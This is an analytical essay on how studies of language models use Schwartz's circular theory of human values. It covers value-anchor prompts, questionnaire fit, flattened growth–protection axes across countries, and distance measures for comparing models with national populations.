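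Models follow Schwartz's circle most clearly when given a value anchor, a prompt that mentions one value. They then score the other 18 values much as he would expect. To find out why anchors worked so well, Rozen and colleagues averaged the models' scores by distance from the anchored value. Scores were highest at the anchor, fell gradually in both directions and were lowest towards the far side of the circle. A sine wave fitted this pattern well for every model except Gemma 2 9B. This finding describes single profiles, as does Gollan and Witte's similar result for Europeans.

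Given such profiles, though, the circular map follows by arithmetic. Suppose a run with its anchor at angle φ scores a value at angle θ as *a* cos(θ − φ), and the anchors are spread evenly round the circle. The covariance between two values, at θ₁ and θ₂, is then the average over all anchors of

*a* cos(θ₁ − φ) × *a* cos(θ₂ − φ) = (*a*²/2) cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

Dividing the covariance by the variance, *a*²/2, gives a correlation of cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which places the values on a perfect circle. This would happen even if the circle were flattened in every human population, because the researchers chose to space the anchors evenly.

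The researchers could as easily have produced an ellipse. If 225 of the 300 runs had anchors at the social and person ends, and the other 75 at the growth and protection ends, the growth–protection variance would be 75/225, or a third, of the social–person variance. The average map in Rudnev and colleagues' 376 samples is about that flat. In a survey, we can learn something about the respondents from this ratio, but here it reflects only how many times the researchers used each prompt.

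When prompts use names or invented characters, the differences between respondents come from the model, so the map depends on the model's stereotypes. Misfit also rose when the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, went from 0 to 0.7. It increased from 0.42 to 0.82 for Gemma 2 9B with the basic prompt, and from 0.42 to 0.75 for Gemini Pro when prompts gave ages and occupations.

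### Ten value profiles and five populations

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) take the idea of anchors further. Each of their ten prompts begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values", then names one of the basic values and gives a definition adapted from Schwartz and Sagiv (1995). They gave these prompts with the 40-item PVQ to seven models, including Llama-3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, and repeated each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7.

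They tried five ways of mixing the answers into a population, since a country doesn't consist of ten equal groups with one dominant value each. Three of these use a 2020 study by Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, in which about 53% of people had no single dominant value. The last column gives the average similarity to the human value structure across the seven models.

| Population | How the answers are mixed | Similarity |
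| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 10% from each value prompt | 79.4 |
| Human shares, rescaled | Shares of people with each dominant value, scaled up to 100% | 80.9 |
| Human shares, evened out | The same shares, with the other 53% split equally among the ten prompts | 81.8 |
| Human shares plus unprompted model | The same shares, with the model's answers without a value prompt standing in for the 53% | 82.8 |
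| Model-specific | More weight for prompts whose answers come closer to the human pattern | 78.8 |

The mix that included unprompted answers did best for six of the seven models. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that a model without a value prompt best stands in for people without a dominant value. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a gain of one to three points. If the unprompted answers hardly vary, as in some of the earlier runs, they add a large group at a single point on the map, and nearly all the differences between respondents still come from the ten prompts.

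The prompts also contain some of the answers to the PVQ. The universalism prompt mentions equality and environmental protection, and the PVQ has portraits of people who care about equal treatment and nature. In a separate test, Yehudai and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about politics, religion, ethics and personality, then correlated how often the models agreed when prompted with each of the four higher-order values. Opposing higher-order values correlated negatively, as the theory predicts. The pattern was less consistent when the prompts named a value without defining it, so Schwartz's own definitions seem to supply part of the structure.

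It is unclear which people the models resemble, because Yehudai and colleagues do not say whose answers provided the human value structure. For the tests of behaviour, they describe their human samples in detail, including 246 Israeli psychology students, 46 Israeli business students and 1,857 people from Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States. They acknowledge that the cultural background of the human samples could affect the results.

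### How much flattening the fit measures miss

A similarity of around 80% sounds close to human, but the measure says little about the shape of the map. The results table calls the figures correlations, while the methods section defines similarity as 1 minus the misfit that remains after the researchers have rotated and resized the model's map. If the figures follow that definition, it is possible to work out what a flattened circle would score. For evenly spaced values on an ellipse whose height is *h* times its width, the misfit with a perfect circle is

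(1 − *h*)² / (2(1 + *h*²)).

| Map compared with a perfect circle | *h* | Misfit | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of Rudnev and colleagues' samples | .57 | .07 | 93% |
| Half as tall as it is wide | .50 | .10 | 90% |
| Turkey, 2008 | .45 | .13 | 87% |
| A straight line | 0 | .50 | 50% |

On this measure, Turkey's map, one of the flattest in Europe, would be closer to a perfect circle than the maps of nearly all 35 simulated populations are to the human map. The best 2024 result with value anchors was a misfit of 0.10, the same as the misfit between a circle and an ellipse half its height.

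So a simulated population with a misfit of 0.10 could have a growth–protection axis of the right length but a few values out of place, or it could have the values in the right order but an axis far too long or too short. Neither study reports the lengths of the two axes separately, although Strack and Dobewall did so for their national samples.

### The circle in the meaning of words

A model might also reproduce the circle because it has learned what the words mean. Sentences about obeying rules and respecting customs are similar in meaning, and both differ from sentences about adventure. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) tests this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. It reports that embeddings of the PVQ-RR's items recover the value dimensions about as well as human answers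 do. If the wording of the items alone can produce the circle, a model's reproducing it on the questionnaire may be evidence only that the model understands the wording.

Uncentred ratings can form a circle without negative correlations between opposing values, but the embeddings study treats these correlations as essential to the theory and adapts its method to reproduce them.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looks for the circle in a language model's internal activity. The researchers found directions in that activity that correspond to the ten values. For each value, they isolated the part of the direction that is the same whether the model expresses the value unprompted or because a prompt asks for it. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variance among these ten shared directions, compared with about 22% if the variance had been spread evenly over the nine possible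 dimensions. The directions also clustered by higher-order value. The study compared the results with Schwartz's theoretical circle and used no human data.

This approach does not need a population, because a single model has a direction for each of the ten values. But it measures something closer to a relation between meanings than a correlation across people. "Equality" and "wealth" have the same dictionary meanings in Turkey and Austria, even though the importance people place on them correlates differently in the two countries.

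Models may also have been trained on descriptions of the theory. Schwartz's questionnaires and many articles about them are online, and *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that widely used questionnaires are probably in the training data. If so, a model could give coherent answers from memory.

### Labelling text with values

To get round this, Han and colleagues replaced the questionnaire with everyday text. They collected 104 questions from chats with language models, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each, 520 in all. They then recruited 681 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants. All of them filled in the PVQ-21, and about 46 people rated each reply on how similar it was to their own thoughts. The researchers labelled a reply with universalism, for example, if people who scored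 higher on universalism tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts.

Labelling a text by the values of the people who agree with it is better than asking people which values it seems to express, because a text can sound benevolent without appealing especially to people who value benevolence. Han and colleagues checked samples from two existing datasets and found that only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched the values of the people who agreed with them.

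Their own labels are also uncertain, since many could be due to chance. They tested 5,200 pairs (520 replies and ten values) and accepted a correlation if it was beyond ±.3 and significant at the 5% level, which gave 549 links between replies and values. With 46 raters, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±.3 about 4% of the time, so around 220 links would have appeared even if the replies had nothing to do with anyone's values.

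The researchers then asked 44 models how similar each labelled reply was to their own thoughts, using six versions of the prompt at temperature 0. Most models rated replies linked to benevolence, security and self-direction higher than those linked to tradition, power and achievement. These ratings show which values the models favour, but not whether the values form a circle. One could test that by treating each model as a respondent and correlating the values, but many of the models come from the same few companies, so they would be an unusual population.

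When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. The regular wave pattern that value anchors produced may therefore depend partly on the questionnaire's wording, though some of the mismatch could come from unreliable labels.

The researchers also had GPT-4o answer as men and women of different ages, religions and political views, and compared the results with 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. GPT-4o scored 0.51 higher on conformity and 0.58 higher on tradition when answering as a man than as a woman. Among the survey respondents, the gender difference in conformity was 0.02, and women scored 0.11 higher on tradition. In a simulated population of half men and half women, the model's gender stereotype alone would add about 0.07 (¼ × 0.51 × 0.58) to the covariance between tradition and conformity,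 while gender adds almost nothing among real people.

Other researchers train programs to find Schwartz's values in text, usually without using the circle. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) includes a drawing of the circle, with the note that "no experiment consumes the circular structure". In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the 19 values in about 74,000 sentences, and tested whether it helped to penalise labels on the far side of the circle from the correct ones. The penalty helped only slightly, and no more than the same penalty with the 19 values in random order.

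Yeste and Rosso had more success when they applied the circle after training, to choose between possible sets of labels for a sentence. The chosen sets became more coherent only with Schwartz's order. But Yeste and Rosso measured coherence by distance on Schwartz's circle, so a random order was unlikely to improve it. They also treated the values as equally spaced, which Schwartz never claimed. Only about 12% of the test sentences with any value had more than one, so the data gave little evidence about which values occur together.

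The labelling procedure can itself make some values appear related. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people label 5,211 social media posts, starting with broad groups of values. Labellers considered the narrower values in a group only if they thought the post expressed that group, so values in the same group will tend to occur together regardless of the posts' content. The labellers often disagreed with each other, and an off-the-shelf language model's labels matched theirs even less closely.

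*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used five language models to classify each question in the World Values Survey by which of the ten basic values it measures. All five classified the question about the importance of friends as measuring both stimulation and conformity. These values are on opposite sides of the circle, and counting the same answer towards both scores pushes their correlation upwards. An analysis of value structure based on such scores could therefore understate how much the two values conflict among respondents.

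### "Validated across 82 countries"

Papers that apply the theory to language models usually justify the choice in one sentence. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) says the theory "has been validated across 82 countries". *Do LLMs Have Values?* calls it "extensively validated across cultures", and Han and colleagues call the PVQ-21 questions "universally validated". In *Lessons Without Borders?*, a study of the morals that people and models draw from stories, Wu and Piper (2026) simply refer to "Schwartz's theory of universal values".

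Such statements confuse the number of countries where researchers have used a questionnaire with the number where the circle fits. Researchers have used Schwartz's questionnaires in well over 82 countries, including Turkey, Ukraine, Ghana and the Philippines, but the growth–protection axis fits badly in the last two.

How much the circle's fit matters depends on the study. Lee had eight models each choose between pairs of values in 14,175 invented dilemmas. Four models chose universalism most often and four chose security. These rankings don't depend on the circle's shape, although Lee adopted the theory partly because it defines which values conflict. Han and colleagues rely more on their claim that the PVQ-21 is valid everywhere. They argue that this makes the limited ethnic diversity of their raters less of a concern, but which replies go with which values depends on how values correlate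 among those raters. They are more cautious about the European Social Survey, which they say may not reflect values outside the West.

Rozen and colleagues say that researchers have tested the theory in nearly 100 countries and found both similarities and differences between populations, but they still call it a "stable and extremely general baseline". Neither they nor Yehudai and colleagues cite Fontaine and colleagues' study of 38 countries, Strack and Dobewall's study of Europe, or Rudnev and colleagues' study of 104 countries. Both cite Schwartz and Cieciuch, who report that the growth–protection axis matches less well in less developed countries, but neither mentions that result. Yehudai and colleagues also cite Schwartz and Sagiv's article on how value structures differ between cultures, but only as the source of their prompts.

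Epstein and colleagues are unusual in saying who the early respondents were. They report that the original theory drew on 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries.

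## What the misfit means for a worldwide measure of AI values

A short growth–protection axis harms some uses of Schwartz's theory much more than others. AI researchers use the theory to label texts, check whether a model's answers are coherent, infer a low score on one value from a high score on its opposite, and measure how far a model's values are from those of a country's people. Measuring that distance requires a scale that works the same way everywhere, and some papers say they have one. *Do LLMs Have Values?* places 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in what it calls a "unified coordinate system". Lee says that the theory's cross-cultural validation allows "meaningful comparison", although Lee's study compares models only with each other.

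### Labels

A value can serve as a label for texts if people recognise the category and can tell when a text belongs in it. Wu and Piper had language models judge which of the ten values appeared in the morals that people and models drew from stories. Morals written by models expressed Schwartz's values more often than those written by people, whichever model did the labelling. This result doesn't depend on how the values correlate across people, so it would be the same even if people's answers showed no growth–protection axis.

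The bigger problem with labels is that people disagree about what a text expresses. In one example from Epstein and colleagues, all the labellers saw concern for everyone in the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. The posts came from the feeds of 281 people in the United States, so the study can't show how readers elsewhere would label them. A farmer who thinks of nature as clean water for his children might label a post about river pollution as security. Such differences in meaning would make the labels less useful in his country even if people's values there fit Schwartz's circle perfectly.

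### Coherence checks

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera treat a model's value structure as human-like if opposing values correlate negatively and compatible values do not. Most human samples would fail this test, because self-transcendence and openness to change correlated negatively in almost all the samples of Rudnev and colleagues, even though they are compatible neighbours on the circle. If scores are not centred, even opposing values correlate positively, so people fail the other half of the test. Yehudai and colleagues also calculated their correlations across topics such as religion and politics, not across people, so these surveys contain no direct human equivalent.

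They also found that models prompted with conservation or self-enhancement agreed more with conservative political views than models prompted with the other two higher-order values, and they count this as human-like. The two pairs of values are the two ends of the growth–protection axis, which can't explain much political disagreement in a country where people hardly differ on it. A simulated Turkish public might therefore be more accurate if it lacked this pattern.

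A coherence check should therefore use the value structure of the population a model is meant to imitate, not an average of many populations. The same caution applies when the population is a set of models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between them. If the members of a population differ mainly along one dimension, their answers won't form a circle, even though each member may answer consistently.

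Researchers can also check coherence without using the circle, by asking people whether they agree with statements for and against the same trait. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a study that did this. People who agreed with the statements for a trait tended to disagree with those against it, with correlations of −.69 to −.82. In language models the correlations were +.61 to +.81, so models that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's. If models answer values questionnaires in the same way, their maps may mostly reflect response bias.

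### Trade-offs

According to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), researchers can use Schwartz's theory to build utility functions, which score how much someone wants an outcome. They could use these functions to predict decisions or to judge whether models debating across cultures have reached a consensus. If a utility function assumes the circle's trade-offs, it will treat a stronger wish for one value as a weaker wish for the opposite value.

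Rudnev and colleagues report correlations that let us check how well this works. For someone one standard deviation above average on self-transcendence, the table gives the expected scores on the other three higher-order values, in standard deviations. It gives them for a country one standard deviation below average in log income and for a country one standard deviation above.

| Higher-order value | Position relative to self-transcendence | Poorer country | Richer country |
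| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-enhancement | opposite | −.54 | −.58 |
| Openness to change | neighbour | −.50 | −.32 |
| Conservation | neighbour | +.17 | −.01 |

In the richer country, concern for others correlates much more negatively with self-enhancement, its opposite on the circle, than with openness, one of its neighbours. The circle predicts this difference, which is .26 in the richer country but only .04 in the poorer one, where the two correlations are almost equally low. Centring lowers all these correlations, so the differences between them matter more than their signs.

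Suppose the only information a negotiating program has about the people it represents is that they care a lot about equality. In both the richer and the poorer country, it can reasonably infer that they care less than other people about wealth and status. But in the poorer country, it can't infer that they are much more likely to value openness than self-enhancement, even though openness is next to self-transcendence, which includes equality, on the circle. Trade-offs along the social–person axis are easier to apply across countries than those along the growth–protection axis.

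Researchers can measure trade-offs directly instead of assuming that a model at the growth end of the axis must put little weight on protection. That assumption would have been wrong about security in Lee's forced-choice dilemmas, where all eight models had both universalism and security among their three most frequent choices. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose universalism in 92.2% of the dilemmas that included it and security in 77.7%.

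This doesn't refute the circle, because universalism and security are not exact opposites. On the European map by Strack and Dobewall, the portraits of equal treatment and secure surroundings are 78 degrees apart. Forced choices can also depend heavily on the details of the story. Lee had the models write five versions of each dilemma, and they made the same choice in all five only 57–69% of the time.

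### How far is a model from a country's people?

Suppose a model scores 0.47 units above a country's average on the growth–protection axis, where one unit is the standard deviation of answers to a single portrait. Strack and Dobewall put the variance on this axis at 22% for Austria in 2002 and 2% for Turkey in 2008. Taking square roots gives standard deviations of about 0.47 and 0.14 units, so the model would be about one standard deviation above the average in Austria and more than three above it in Turkey.

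The model is therefore one standard deviation from the average Austrian but 3.3 from the average Turk (√(22/2) = √11 ≈ 3.3). If scores are normally distributed, about 16% of Austrians but only about one Turk in 2,200 are further towards growth than the model. The comparison assumes that answers to single portraits vary equally in the two samples. Strack and Dobewall worked from correlations, which don't show how much answers vary.

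The raw gap shows how differently the model and the average person answer, while the gap in standard deviations shows how unusual the model would be among that country's people. Both measures are legitimate, but equal raw gaps in two countries don't mean that the model is equally typical of both.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* uses a measure called the 2-Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions instead of just their averages. For a single axis and normal distributions, it is

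distance² = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)².

This takes account of how much people in a country vary, but it doesn't divide the gap between averages by that variation. Suppose, for example, that the model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.10. Its distance from Austria is √(0.47² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.60, and its distance from Turkey is √(0.47² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.47. The model counts as closer to Turkey because its answers and those of the Turkish sample both vary little, even though almost nobody in Turkey would answer as it does.

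In the study, 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country. This probably had only a modest effect on the results, because the gap between averages made up about 92% of the squared distance. But it also means that the measure is close to a raw distance and can't show how unusual a model would be in a particular country. Most models were further from even the nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). This is evidence that the models' average answers differ from people's, but it doesn't show whether they differ along the axes on which people vary.

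### A profile that is ordinary in one country and rare in another

Models often combine high openness with high self-transcendence. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models answered the 40-item PVQ and rated self-direction, universalism and benevolence high but power, achievement and tradition low. Their ratings correlated at .91 with those of the 47 human participants. This doesn't show that the models are typical of people, because the sample was small and an average can resemble the models' profile even if few individuals share it.

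The correlation between the two higher-order values partly determines how rare the combination is. Assuming normally distributed scores, about 1% of people in the richer country of the earlier table would be at least one standard deviation above their country's average on both values, compared with about 0.4% in the poorer country. If the values were uncorrelated, it would be 2.5%.

That seemingly small difference is relative to each country's own average. In less developed countries, the average person usually puts more weight on protection, so a model with a fixed score is further from the average there. The growth class found in Europe, a looser definition of the same profile, includes about 20% of Europeans but nobody in some of the less developed countries. A model with this profile would therefore resemble a sizeable minority in some countries and hardly anyone in others.

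### The case for a shared frame

A defender of Schwartz's theory can point out that its main oppositions hold very widely. In the samples Rudnev and colleagues analysed, opposing values were on average the least compatible, and Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz found support for the circle across Europe. Results from the revised questionnaire also support the theory, since most of the 49 groups that answered it matched on both diagonal axes.

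A shared frame can also be useful when populations are spread differently within it. Economists can compare dollar incomes between a country where everyone earns about the same and one where incomes vary hugely, because the comparison doesn't require a dollar to buy the same status in both. Even Strack and Dobewall needed a shared frame to criticize the circle. Without one, they could not have said how much shorter the growth–protection axis was in Turkey than in Austria.

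This is a good reason to place models and people on one map, but a weaker one for assuming that the trade-offs are the same, or a given distance equally unusual, everywhere. The argument also depends on the questions meaning much the same to everyone who answers them.

### Using each country's own correlations

*Do LLMs Have Values?* argues for comparing distributions, including how values vary together within each country, because a model can match a country's averages without matching its structure. Researchers could go further and calculate the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each gap between the model and the country by the country's own variation and accounts for correlations between values. Rudnev and colleagues have published the correlations from their samples, so part of the data needed for 104 countries already exists, though only for the four higher-order values.

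One drawback is that the scaled distance is very sensitive to small changes in variance when an axis is short. If Turkey's growth–protection variance were 3% instead of 2%, the model in the example would be 2.7 standard deviations from the average Turk, not 3.3. Scaling also makes a model look closer to countries whose people disagree more. A developer could then report a small distance from a divided country even though the model was far from its average citizen. Reporting both the raw and the scaled distance would make this easier to notice.

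### Reporting the two axes separately

Rudnev and colleagues recommend the social–person and growth–protection axes for describing individual and cultural differences, but say that researchers need to learn more about how reliable the axes are across cultures. Strack and Dobewall add that two continuous axes are practical because researchers don't have to separate ten values that the PVQ-21 barely distinguishes.

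Reporting only the social–person axis would be safer for comparisons between countries, but it would hide much of what is distinctive about the models. On Strack and Dobewall's map, the portraits about equal treatment, helping others and making one's own decisions average 0.38 towards the social side and 0.73 towards the growth end. A model that stressed these three equally would look only moderately social, because its preference for independence would partly cancel its concern for others. Reporting both axes, along with how much people in each country vary on them, would be better.

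### Testing invariance before comparing

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz argued in 2008 that researchers should test whether a questionnaire works the same way in each country before comparing the results. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with European populations on the PVQ-21, applies this argument to AI. It cites Alemán and Woods, who warn that value measures from the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If they are right, the survey with the widest coverage is least reliable where Schwartz's circle fits worst. *Do LLMs Have Values?* uses 242 questions from this survey and scores each the same way for every country.

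Some researchers think the requirement is too strict. According to *GYROval*, these include Christian Welzel, the political scientist who created the index of emancipative values that the benchmark uses. Sokolov found that the index lacks invariance across countries, except for the part that measures pro-choice attitudes. A strict requirement would therefore exclude many comparisons, including some that are probably roughly right, but relaxing it risks mistaking differences in how people understand a question for differences in their values.

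An axis can still be short after the questions pass an invariance test, so the distance problem would remain. Tests on people also can't show that the questions measure the same thing in a model, which might agree with both a statement and its opposite. Language further complicates the comparison, because *People Are Not Just Their Countries* prompted its models only in English, while the Europeans it compared them with answered in many languages.

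### Starting from people or from AI conversations

Cross-cultural researchers who use etic methods assume that a concept is comparable everywhere, while those who use emic methods look for what is specific to a culture. Schwartz's questionnaires are etic. An emic study might ask people in Ghana what matters to them and build categories from their answers. This could reveal values that Schwartz's list misses, but an AI model's score on those categories would be hard to compare with its score on categories built from Austrians' answers.

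Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, propose working with individuals instead of groups. They turned the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into short statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". They gave a model up to 200 of a person's statements and asked it to predict other statements by the same person. This method doesn't require a value circle or assuming that people in the same country think alike.

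The method needs a lot of information about each person and, so far, doesn't work very well. In the simpler version of the task, GPT-4o chose correctly 63.5% of the time when given 200 statements, while always choosing the most common answer worldwide was correct 65.0% of the time. A smaller model that Jiang and colleagues trained on other people's answers reached 73.6%. The method still depends on the survey, so it can't reveal values that the survey's questions don't cover.

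Epstein and colleagues make a similar proposal for labels. Their program uses a few of a person's ratings to predict how that person sees Schwartz's values in social media posts. Its predictions matched people's ratings better than other people's labels did. This method handles disagreement between people well, but it keeps Schwartz's categories, and a label fitted to one person is weak evidence about a country.

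Researchers could also start from the models instead of from human surveys. *Do LLMs Have Values?* suggests developing "LLM-native" methods that find value dimensions in a model's internal representations. Han and colleagues took some of their questions from real AI conversations, but they still treated people's PVQ scores as the correct measure of their values. Categories built entirely from such conversations might describe models better, but they would leave out people who never use a chatbot. Researchers would also still have to ask people the same questions to measure how far a model's values are from theirs.
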